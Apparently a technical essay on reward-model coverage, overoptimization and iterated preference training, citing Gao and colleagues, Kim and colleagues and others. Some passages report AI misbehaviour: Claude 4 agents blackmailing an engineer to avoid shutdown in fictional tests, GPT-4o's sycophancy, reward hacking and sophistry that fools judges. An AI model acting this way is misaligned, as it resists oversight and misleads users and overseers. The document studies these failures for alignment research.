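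Studies have found two different ways that networks extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network (whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) quickly becomes a straight line in any direction away from the origin. A reward model that extrapolated this way would continue a trend like "longer is better" indefinitely. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A reward model that did this would score unusual responses as about average, so a policy would gain little by producing them.

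Even if a reward model gives most strange responses average scores, the exceptions matter because policy training favors responses with high scores. If 999 out of 1,000 strange responses get an average score and one gets a very high score, training will tend to push the policy strongly towards that one.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the damage

The gold-reward experiment is still the standard measurement of how much harm this does. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). Reinforcement learning therefore loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n sampling. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope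 is infinite. Gao and colleagues interpret b mainly as a measure of how badly the proxy fails outside its training distribution.

On that reading, larger reward models extrapolate better. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, a single value of *a* fitted the reinforcement learning runs for every reward model size, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Policies trained against smaller and larger reward models make similar gains at first, but the larger reward models go wrong later. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

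More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times over the same comparisons changed nothing, so the models were limited by too little information rather than too few training steps.

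Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or through data. This is some evidence against the view that old test sets hide the problem, though Gao and colleagues call it weak. It also comes from best-of-1,000 sampling, which can't make any response more than 1,000 times as likely as before.

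The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. At a given KL divergence, it allowed a higher proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early, since it limits how far the policy moves without making the reward model's scores more accurate. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes the penalty as inadequate on its own, because a policy can exploit reward model errors in the region it can still reach under the penalty.

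The formula also predicts that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, so that each new reward model extrapolates as well as the last.

Later experiments found the same divergence with other kinds of reward. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Under weak KL penalties, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training reward was a score based on written marking criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the proxy was a language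 model that reasons before it judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the proxy rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. That paper notes that the divergence doesn't identify a mechanism, and the same caution applies to the other results. Bad extrapolation would produce a hump-shaped curve, but other faults in a proxy could too.

### How much more data buys

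Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the most that any method can gain in true reward is

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument is fairly intuitive. Treat each response's reward as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels say nothing about any others. The best one can do is to pick the top response among those 2pM, and the top of N draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log N).

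√log M grows slowly, rising by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. The formula also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to train, should grow with log M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the budget.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they added noise to the labels for the smallest proxy, log M fit slightly better than √log M. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root in the law.

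The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies. The original model wrote a pool of 8,192 responses for each test prompt, so selecting or reweighting could make a response at most 8,192 times as likely as under that model. Every prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, and the experiments increased the amount of data only by adding prompts.

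The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the labels, and optimizing it harder can't lower the true reward on average. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong, as with the reward model whose only input was length.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

A fixed reward sometimes stays accurate while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100 steps. The reward came from a judge that their company, FuturixAI, had built on a 27-billion-parameter model. The judge estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without access to the reference answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted two calibration parameters using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze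 the judge.

They compared the judge with the answer key on 25,600 answers from a changing policy, 256 from each step. After grouping answers by the judge's stated probability, they measured its calibration error, the average gap between that probability and the actual share of correct answers. The error was 0.074, against 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-word probabilities. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy was learning to get high rewards for wrong answers. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached by training on the answer key itself.

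This result is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed reward must fail once the policy changes, since the judge was calibrated without using the policy or its answers. But the conditions were favourable. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, and a strong model can often work out the right answer to a maths problem for itself, which is close to the case where the reward model can represent the true reward. The result also comes from a single run of only a hundred steps. The gold score in *Rubric Dropout* was still rising at that point, although steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable.

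The judge did worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The change of prompts probably explains most of that. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can miss the case that breaks the code if it reads the code without running it. They could find these errors because the tasks came with answer keys or tests, but a request like "help me write to my landlord" comes with nothing comparable.

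### Which errors do harm

Even a reward model that misranks many new responses may train a good policy, because some mistakes have little effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones do harm. Their starting point is how policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change a response's probability. In the simplest case, where responses share no features,

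rate of change of the response's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The policy converts each response's logit into a probability. A response's logit rises only if the response scores above the policy's current average, and it rises much faster for a common response than for a rare one that exceeds the average by the same amount.

| Error in the proxy reward | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
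| A bad response scores above the best one | | Harmful: the policy can learn to write it |
| A bad response gets a middling score | It is more common than the best response | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score falls below the policy's initial average | The response is not the best one | Usually harmless |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Training is short enough | Harmless |
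| A mediocre response scores too low | It is more common than the best response | Helpful: the policy passes it by |

The last row is surprising. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the common mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre response an incorrect reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The delay in the first case depends on how rare the best response is, and their theorem shows that it can be arbitrarily long.

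The row about rare responses matters most for coverage, but its guarantee that errors on poorly covered behaviours do little harm holds only for a limited training time. It requires the response's initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training goes on. With an error of one point, features of length at most 1, and a tolerance of one percentage point in the final policy, the guarantee lasts about half a unit of training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps) for a response with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000. For a response a hundred times rarer, it lasts only about twice as long. After that, the error may or may not matter. Real language models also share features between responses, so a rare behaviour can gain probability when training rewards similar, more common ones.

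Some evidence suggests that early effects are a poor guide to later ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues (2026), who made controlled edits to a reward model and forecast before training how the policy would respond. Their ranking of the edits held for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200, although their ranking of real reward model upgrades held up.

Shang and colleagues proved their results for a policy with a single prompt, fixed features and exact gradients, then tried to apply them to real language models. They adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore a misranking when the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models and checked how well each version of accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward. The adjusted version usually predicted the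 gain better than the ordinary one, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing which errors are harmless in theory therefore helps only a little in predicting how a particular reward model will perform.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also finds that label accuracy can matter less than expected. Models trained on the majority answer among their own attempts, which is often wrong, achieved most of the gain from training on true answers. Majority labels from an earlier policy were nearly as accurate as those from the current policy, but they shrank the training update far more.

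When a response is new to the reward model, a score that is too high is easier to detect than one that is too low. If the score is too high and the policy can reach the response, training will make the response more frequent and the mistake will show up in the output. If the score is too low, the policy will produce the response less often. This is a serious loss when the response is the best one available, but the only sign of it is that the output doesn't improve.

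## Telling a coverage failure from other failures

When a policy writes bad responses that its reward model scores highly, the cause may be that a different model generated the responses in the preference data. It may also be that the labellers were fooled, their instructions changed, or the prompts are unlike the old ones. The bad responses can look the same whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different repair. A developer who buys thousands of new comparisons of the latest policy's responses will waste the money if the labellers can't judge them.

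The most direct test is to get fresh, competent labels on the new behaviour, keep everything else fixed, and see whether they correct the score.

1. Have the new policy write two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the original set.
2. Have the original labellers judge the pairs under the original instructions. Check a sample of their choices against those of an expert who has plenty of time and the right tools.
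3. Refit the same reward model with these comparisons added, and test it on new pairs held back from the fit.
4. As a control, do the same with 1,000 extra pairs from the old generator.

If the new pairs correct the score and the control pairs don't, the cause is the change of generator. For the behaviour that went from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 5, about 320 of the new pairs contrast it with an alternative, while probably none of the control pairs do. If labellers reject the behaviour 70% of the time, about 224 of those 320 labels should go against it and 96 in favour, which is far too uneven a split to be chance.

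The refit can fail even when coverage is the problem. A reward model that can score responses only by length would barely change if 1,000 new pairs were added to 44,000 old ones, so fitting it to the new pairs alone is also worthwhile. Another useful test is to reweight the old labels towards responses the new policy favours, as Ackermann and colleagues did. If reweighting fixes the reward model, the old data already contained the necessary evidence and no more data is needed.

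A corrected score also doesn't prove that the error caused the bad behaviour, since Shang and colleagues showed that many reward errors have little effect on training. To find out whether it did, the developer has to retrain the policy from the same starting point against the corrected reward model and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### What "hidden" means

A reward model's failure is hidden when the training reward rises and accuracy on held-out old comparisons stays high while the error on the current policy's responses grows. The steady accuracy isn't reassuring, because the reward model and test set are fixed within a round, so the accuracy can't change whatever the policy does. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, the reward model still ranks 98% of old pairs of unequal quality correctly when the true reward has fallen almost to zero.

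*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Training favours responses with a high r, whether it comes from q or s, so training amplifies both. If s barely varies among the old responses, or rises and falls with q, a test on those responses won't expose s.

Public benchmarks have a similar weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that they measure accuracy on other models' responses, although policy training uses the reward model only on the policy's own. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that benchmark scores across 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. The scores were much less informative about PPO, which the team ran with 17 reward models. Reward models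 scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and some top scorers often failed to improve the policy at all.

The largest drop came from building the reward model on a different base model from the policy's, which can happen without any change in the comparisons. That result shouldn't count as evidence for the coverage claim, because a failure can be hidden without being a coverage failure.

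### Wrong labels and changed standards

Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained by comparing flat images of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the labellers from that angle. Labelling more samples from the latest policy would have repeated the mistake, whereas a second camera would have fixed it.

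This suggests that we can identify wrong labels by having better-informed judges relabel the old pairs, then refitting the reward model without adding new responses. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. If a reward model trained on those choices favours invented addresses, someone only has to click the links in the old pairs and correct the labels.

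Another error in the same work is harder to diagnose. The reward model strongly preferred a detailed but inaccurate account of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because a person wrote the inaccurate answer, while all the training responses came from language models. That would be a coverage failure. But they also say they didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so the labels may have taught the model to prefer confident errors. One could test this by showing many such pairs to the usual workers. If they choose the honest reply and training on their labels corrects the score, the coverage explanation is right. If they choose the confident but inaccurate reply, the labels are at fault.

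Wrong labels and poor coverage can also occur together. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses work on "unintended sophistry", in which preference training exploits judges' biases and makes a model look better to people than it is. Labellers who judged the old generator's responses competently may therefore misjudge the new policy's, so the expert check has to use the new responses. Giving labellers more time may not be enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

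A changed labelling standard is easier to detect. The developer asks the current labellers to relabel a sample of old pairs under the current instructions. If more labels flip than the usual disagreement between labellers would explain, the standard has moved, since the responses are the same. Without this check, the developer could mistake a changed standard for a coverage failure, because fresh labels can correct the score just by reflecting the new standard. In that case, newly labelled pairs from the old generator would correct it too.

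Raters' standards may change even when the written instructions stay the same. When Bai and colleagues rated their early models again, the gaps between them were smaller than before. They mainly blame a change in how they sampled responses, but they also suggest that the workforce may have changed, or that workers may have expected more because they had mostly been using better models.

### A gap in the prompts

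A policy may behave well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones even if nobody has retrained it. To separate the effects of prompt shift and response shift, one has to vary prompts and responses independently. LeVine and colleagues did this with a reward model for English summaries, translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
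|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Calibration error also rose when the responses changed. In a related experiment that altered random words, moderate changes to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model's confidence would have been a poor warning of the drop. Translation is an odd stand-in for a new policy, though, and the result depends on the original labels still being right for the translated summaries.

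Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, came closer to a real change of generator. They kept a dataset's prompts, sampled new responses from a Llama 3 model before and after several rounds of DPO, and had GPT-4 label them using the dataset's original procedure. To test a change of prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers. Under both kinds of shift, the implicit reward of a DPO policy was less accurate than a separate reward model, so the damage depends on the reward model as well as on the data.

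In a live system, the developer can have the old generator answer the new prompts and collect labels on those answers. If the reward model also misjudges these answers, the new prompts are at least part of the problem.

Conversation history matters here too, because everything before the response is part of the prompt. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model greatly overestimated how often people would prefer later versions of the policy. But they had used it to score single replies added to conversations that other models had begun, while people judged whole conversations with the policy itself. Scoring the conversations that people had judged removed a significant part of the discrepancy, so that part came from the mismatch between the two sets of conversations rather than from a failure of the reward model.

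### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of the policy, which learns the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard example of a game-playing agent that gets a reward if and only if it collects a coin. In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) produces a similar failure in a language model by training it on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. The reward is correct on every question, but the policy learns to choose answers by their position.

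Scoring the bad responses with the reward model identifies this failure. If the model already ranks them below good ones, fresh labels have nothing to correct. The fix is to keep the reward and train the policy on cases where the intended goal and the learned goal call for different behaviour, for example by moving the coin or putting the right answer under B, C and D.

This distinction is harder to draw with DPO, because the policy is its own reward model. One test is to fit a separate reward model to the same comparisons. If that model ranks the bad responses correctly, the comparisons contained the necessary information and DPO failed to use it.

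### Pairs that have become harder to judge

A reward model's accuracy can fall even if its scores are perfect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such a model agrees with the judge only 88% of the time when two responses are two points apart. If a better policy writes two good answers half a point apart, agreement falls to 62%.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores. They give three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more skill, the training data contain few such answers, and two high scores tend to be close together. Only the shortage of data is a coverage problem, so lower accuracy on these pairs doesn't by itself show a coverage failure. The same is true of the lower accuracy they found on comparisons from later rounds.

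To separate these explanations, the developer can have several qualified people judge each pair, old and new, and compare accuracy on pairs with the same level of agreement, such as those where eight judges in ten chose the same response. If accuracy on these matched pairs is the same for old and new, the new pairs are harder. If accuracy is lower on the new policy's pairs and fresh labels raise it, a coverage failure is a better explanation.

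### Anthropic's harmlessness data

To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and choose the more harmful of two responses. Early policies trained on these comparisons gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well within the usual range.

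Choosing the worse response in a pair also identifies the better one, so no information about that pair is lost. But the conversation continued from the response that the worker chose, so after the first turn the prompts tended to contain an assistant that was already misbehaving. Bai and colleagues say that their models never learned what a sophisticated reply would look like in those conversations. They had hoped the models would act like a hostage negotiator, who explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. This was a real gap in coverage, but the labelling design caused it, mostly through the prompts. A change of generator may have added to the gap in the final dataset, where the comparisons from policies trained with reinforcement learning covered only helpfulness.

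New labels might not have corrected the score. Bai and colleagues point out that if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on. One could ask the original workers to compare curt refusals with skilled attempts to dissuade the user. If they judged the refusals more harmful, the reward model had lacked data. Otherwise, its scores were right, and the problem was asking workers which response was more harmful.

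Anthropic's fix doesn't show whether the failure came from coverage. Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, but it left the harmlessness labels unchanged. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best response instead. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and this often led to errors. The new design could therefore have added the missing comparisons but labeled some of them wrongly.

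### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to that account, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

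This account supports a changed mix of rewards much better than it supports a coverage failure. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. Only the weighting has changed; the individual scores and the primary signal's accuracy about flattery are the same.

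The trial before launch is also evidence against a coverage failure. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and collected their ratings and preferences. This feedback was on the new policy's own responses, and it was favourable. More of it would have favoured the flattery too. The problem with the ratings looks more like wrong labels, since users can like a reply that is bad for them.

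The failure escaped the usual checks. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, though some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". But OpenAI doesn't report accuracy on old comparisons, so outsiders can't tell whether the failure was hidden in the sense defined above.

Coverage may still have contributed, because a reward learned from ratings of earlier, less flattering models might have been extrapolating when it scored the new model's responses. To find out, OpenAI could restore the old weights and retrain. Separately, it could have careful judges label the flattering responses and compare those labels with each reward signal. OpenAI reports neither experiment, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which several changes "may have played a part".

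### Claude 4 and agentic dilemmas

In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models working as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training generalized badly, or the safety training didn't cover such situations and the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They now largely favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat without tool use.

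Their most relevant experiment kept the users' requests the same but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). The tools were useless for the requests, yet scores on the dilemmas improved faster. This is direct evidence that the range of prompts mattered. The size of the effect is less clear, because they write in the introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in the results they describe a "small but significant" improvement in the rate of progress.

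The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training on other skills, such as coding, had caused the problem.

It is also unclear how much of the failure the reward model caused. When the researchers used it to select training examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, it worked less well than a prompted language model, which only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They believe the reward model was "not well calibrated" in this setting. That would be reward misgeneralization, but caused by new prompts.

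Other results suggest that the problem was in the policy. Misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The advice training changed the policy directly, without correcting the reward model, and included nothing like the missing agentic prompts. The success of a repair is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Measuring how much the reward model contributed to the failure would require labelling pairs of agentic responses, refitting only the reward model, and repeating the original training.

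## Whether later rounds widen or narrow coverage

A new round of comparisons widens coverage of some behaviours and narrows it for others. It can help when a reward model fails because nobody compared a certain kind of response, since the new policy writes that kind often and the new round will include many examples. But the new round will also include fewer of the responses that the new policy writes less often than the old generator did.

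### The case that moving the generator helps

The main theoretical argument for repeated rounds is what Kim and colleagues call the coverage improvement principle. They study a version of DPO in which, each round, the current policy writes n pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The reference is always the original model. The goal is to reach the target policy, which maximizes the true penalized reward.

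Each policy in their theory is a list of weights θ on known features φ:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

The original model's weights are all zero, and the target's weights are within distance R of zero. Since features have length at most 1, a target at distance 5 can multiply the odds of one response against another by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r of the target, measured by the feature-based coverage number from earlier, where 1 is ideal and larger numbers are worse.

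1. The round starts with a policy at distance r from the target, whose responses cover the target no worse than C(r).
2. DPO fits a new policy to n labelled pairs of those responses.
3. Leaving out constants, the new policy's distance r′ from the target satisfies r′² ≤ R² · C(r)/n.
4. If r′ is smaller than r, the next batch comes from a policy with better coverage, so the same number of comparisons gives a smaller error.

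At the start r equals R, so step 3 guarantees progress only if n is larger than C(R). This is the batch-size threshold.

Suppose that R is 5, that C(5) is 1,000, and that coverage worsens exponentially with distance. With 2,500 comparisons per round, the formula gives these upper limits on the distance:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage number | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.16 |
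| 2 | 3.16 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

Coverage improves most in the first two rounds. At a distance of 0.1, the policy's odds between any two responses are within about 22% of the target's.

Kim and colleagues prove that without new rounds, a method restricted to the original model's responses can need about C(R)/ε² comparisons to get within distance ε, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.1. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · ln(R/ε), which are 2,500 and 3,900 here. The four equal batches in the table add up to 10,000, more than either figure, because the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. Unequal batches can avoid most of the extra comparisons. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, a schedule can use a large first batch to deal with poor coverage, a large last batch for precision, and smaller ones in between.

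These figures are unsuitable for estimating how many labels to collect, because the constants in the published bound multiply the batch size by at least 280,000 even for a problem with only ten features. The useful result is how the number of labels grows. In offline learning, the effects of poor coverage and higher precision multiply, while in on-policy learning they contribute more or less separately.

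Kim and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, a small Pythia model summarised Reddit posts and a larger reward model labelled its summaries. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly across five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. In the second, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, while three offline passes reached 41.3%.

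These results fit the theory but don't test its mechanism. Win rates and reward scores don't measure coverage, and the on-policy runs also had more labelled pairs, since each round produced a new set. A fairer control would give the offline runs the same number of new pairs from the original model.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes a judge whose choices follow the true preferences exactly. Kim and colleagues point out that if the judge is biased, the policy converges on the judge's preferences instead. In both of their experiments, the judge was a fixed reward model. If such a reward model had been trained only on an old generator's responses, later rounds would be online sampling without fresh labels, and would only fit the policy more closely to what the reward model scores highly.

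The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the target policy. If none does, the guarantee gains an error term that can be large and that more rounds won't remove. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, only medium answers are good, but the model can use only length. Suppose β is 0.2 and each round uses unlimited comparisons from the latest policy alone.

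| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| After round 1 | under 1% | 37% | 63% |
| After round 2 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| After round 3 | under 1% | 25% | 75% |

The first policy writes too many long answers. From comparisons of its responses, the second policy learns that shorter is better, and the third then learns the opposite from comparisons of the second's short answers. Each round corrects the latest mistake but brings back the one before. Keeping older comparisons would reduce these swings, but a policy that relies only on length cannot learn to prefer medium answers to both short and long ones.

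Something similar can happen when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With the circular preferences described earlier (A over B, B over C, C over A), the best-fitting scores change with the generator. The target can then move whenever the policy changes, so the proof no longer has a fixed point to measure distance from.

A batch below the threshold removes the guarantee too. With 900 comparisons per round, the formula in the example gives no improvement after any number of rounds. With 1,100, it gives a distance below 1 after four rounds. The real boundary is probably less sharp, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, but too little data does cause failure in some cases. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, consider a prompt with two possible responses, where the original model almost never writes the better one. Nearly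 every pair then contains the same response twice, so the policy learns nothing from the label. They prove that online DPO, with one pair per round, can miss the better response for as many as ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 but only about 6 when β is 0.05, so the result matters mainly for weak KL penalties.

The two theories agree on this point. The coverage improvement principle applies once the first batch contains some evidence about the target's behaviour. If the batch contains none, sampling from the current policy may not produce any for a very long time.

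### Behaviours that the target policy avoids

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees better coverage only of the target policy, and a good target policy rarely produces bad behaviour. Suppose 10% of the original model's responses show a behaviour whose true reward is one point lower than that of the alternatives. With β at 0.2, only 0.075% of the target policy's responses show it. A batch of 2,500 pairs from the original model would include about 450 that contrast the behaviour with an alternative, while the same number of pairs from the target policy would include about 4.

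Once a policy has mostly stopped a bad behaviour, new comparisons sampled from it will rarely include that behaviour. This is efficient if the only aim is to reach the target policy, because people no longer need to judge something the policy has stopped doing. But a reward model fitted only to the latest batch would have almost no evidence that the behaviour is bad, and if it overrates the behaviour, training could bring it back. The reward model might also have to score a different policy later, or users might find prompts that bring out the behaviour more often. Data that covers only the target policy doesn't provide evidence for those cases.

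### How rounds can preserve mistakes

Training makes overrated behaviours more common and underrated ones rarer, so the next batch contains far more evidence about the overrated ones. Suppose a good behaviour appears in 1% of the original responses, β is 0.2, the reward model gives the behaviour the wrong score relative to the alternatives, and the next round has 10,000 pairs.

| Learned score | Share in the new policy | Pairs with a contrast |
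|---|---|---|
| One point too high | 60% | about 4,800 |
| One point too low | 0.007% | about 1 |

The table assumes that the behaviour and its alternatives are actually equally good. If the judges can tell that they are, 4,800 pairs are plenty to correct the score, but one noisy label is not enough. The original generator would have produced about 200 useful pairs. Later rounds therefore tend to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. This partly helps with reward misgeneralization, because training exploits overestimates, but a mistake in an early round can make a policy permanently lose a good way of answering.

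Preference training tends to lower the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Entropy falls as the policy concentrates on fewer responses. Two independent responses differ in approach 75% of the time if the policy uses four approaches equally often, but only 6% of the time if it uses one approach 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. In the second case, few of the preference labels help determine which approach is best.

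How much the narrowing builds up depends partly on the reference model. Kim and colleagues analyse REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward directly and, in each round, measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy. If every round finds its exact optimum with the same reward, the policy after K rounds is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β)

With β at 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 after one round, by 148 after five, and by 22,000 after ten. Eventually the policy writes only the top-scoring response. In a chat experiment, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already reflected in the policy kept improving and reached 44.1%. These differences are small, and REBEL's penalty strength also changed over the first three rounds, so the results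 only weakly support the prediction.

Under DPO, coverage lost in one round also tends to stay lost in the next. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the DPO optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratio between two equally correct responses. If the last round's policy favors one of two correct solutions 99 to 1 and becomes the new reference, the next round's optimum has the same ratio.

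This feedback is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines as a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. The paper's example is a content recommender that changes the mix of users it serves. A policy in training likewise changes which responses judges see next. A developer can't solve this by waiting for the data to settle, because every correction to the policy changes the data again.

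The paper is mainly about whether a learner has an incentive to cause such shifts. The objective in an ordinary DPO update does not include effects on the next round, so the narrowing is a side effect. If a developer instead selected among policies by the approval each received several rounds later, selection might favour a policy that drove away its harshest users.

### How much diversity models lose

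*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) measured the diversity of Mistral-7B's solutions to maths problems across six rounds of DPO, with the model's own correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. With the standard method, diversity fell steadily. It fell further when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem than when it wrote 10, so sampling more from the current policy didn't help.

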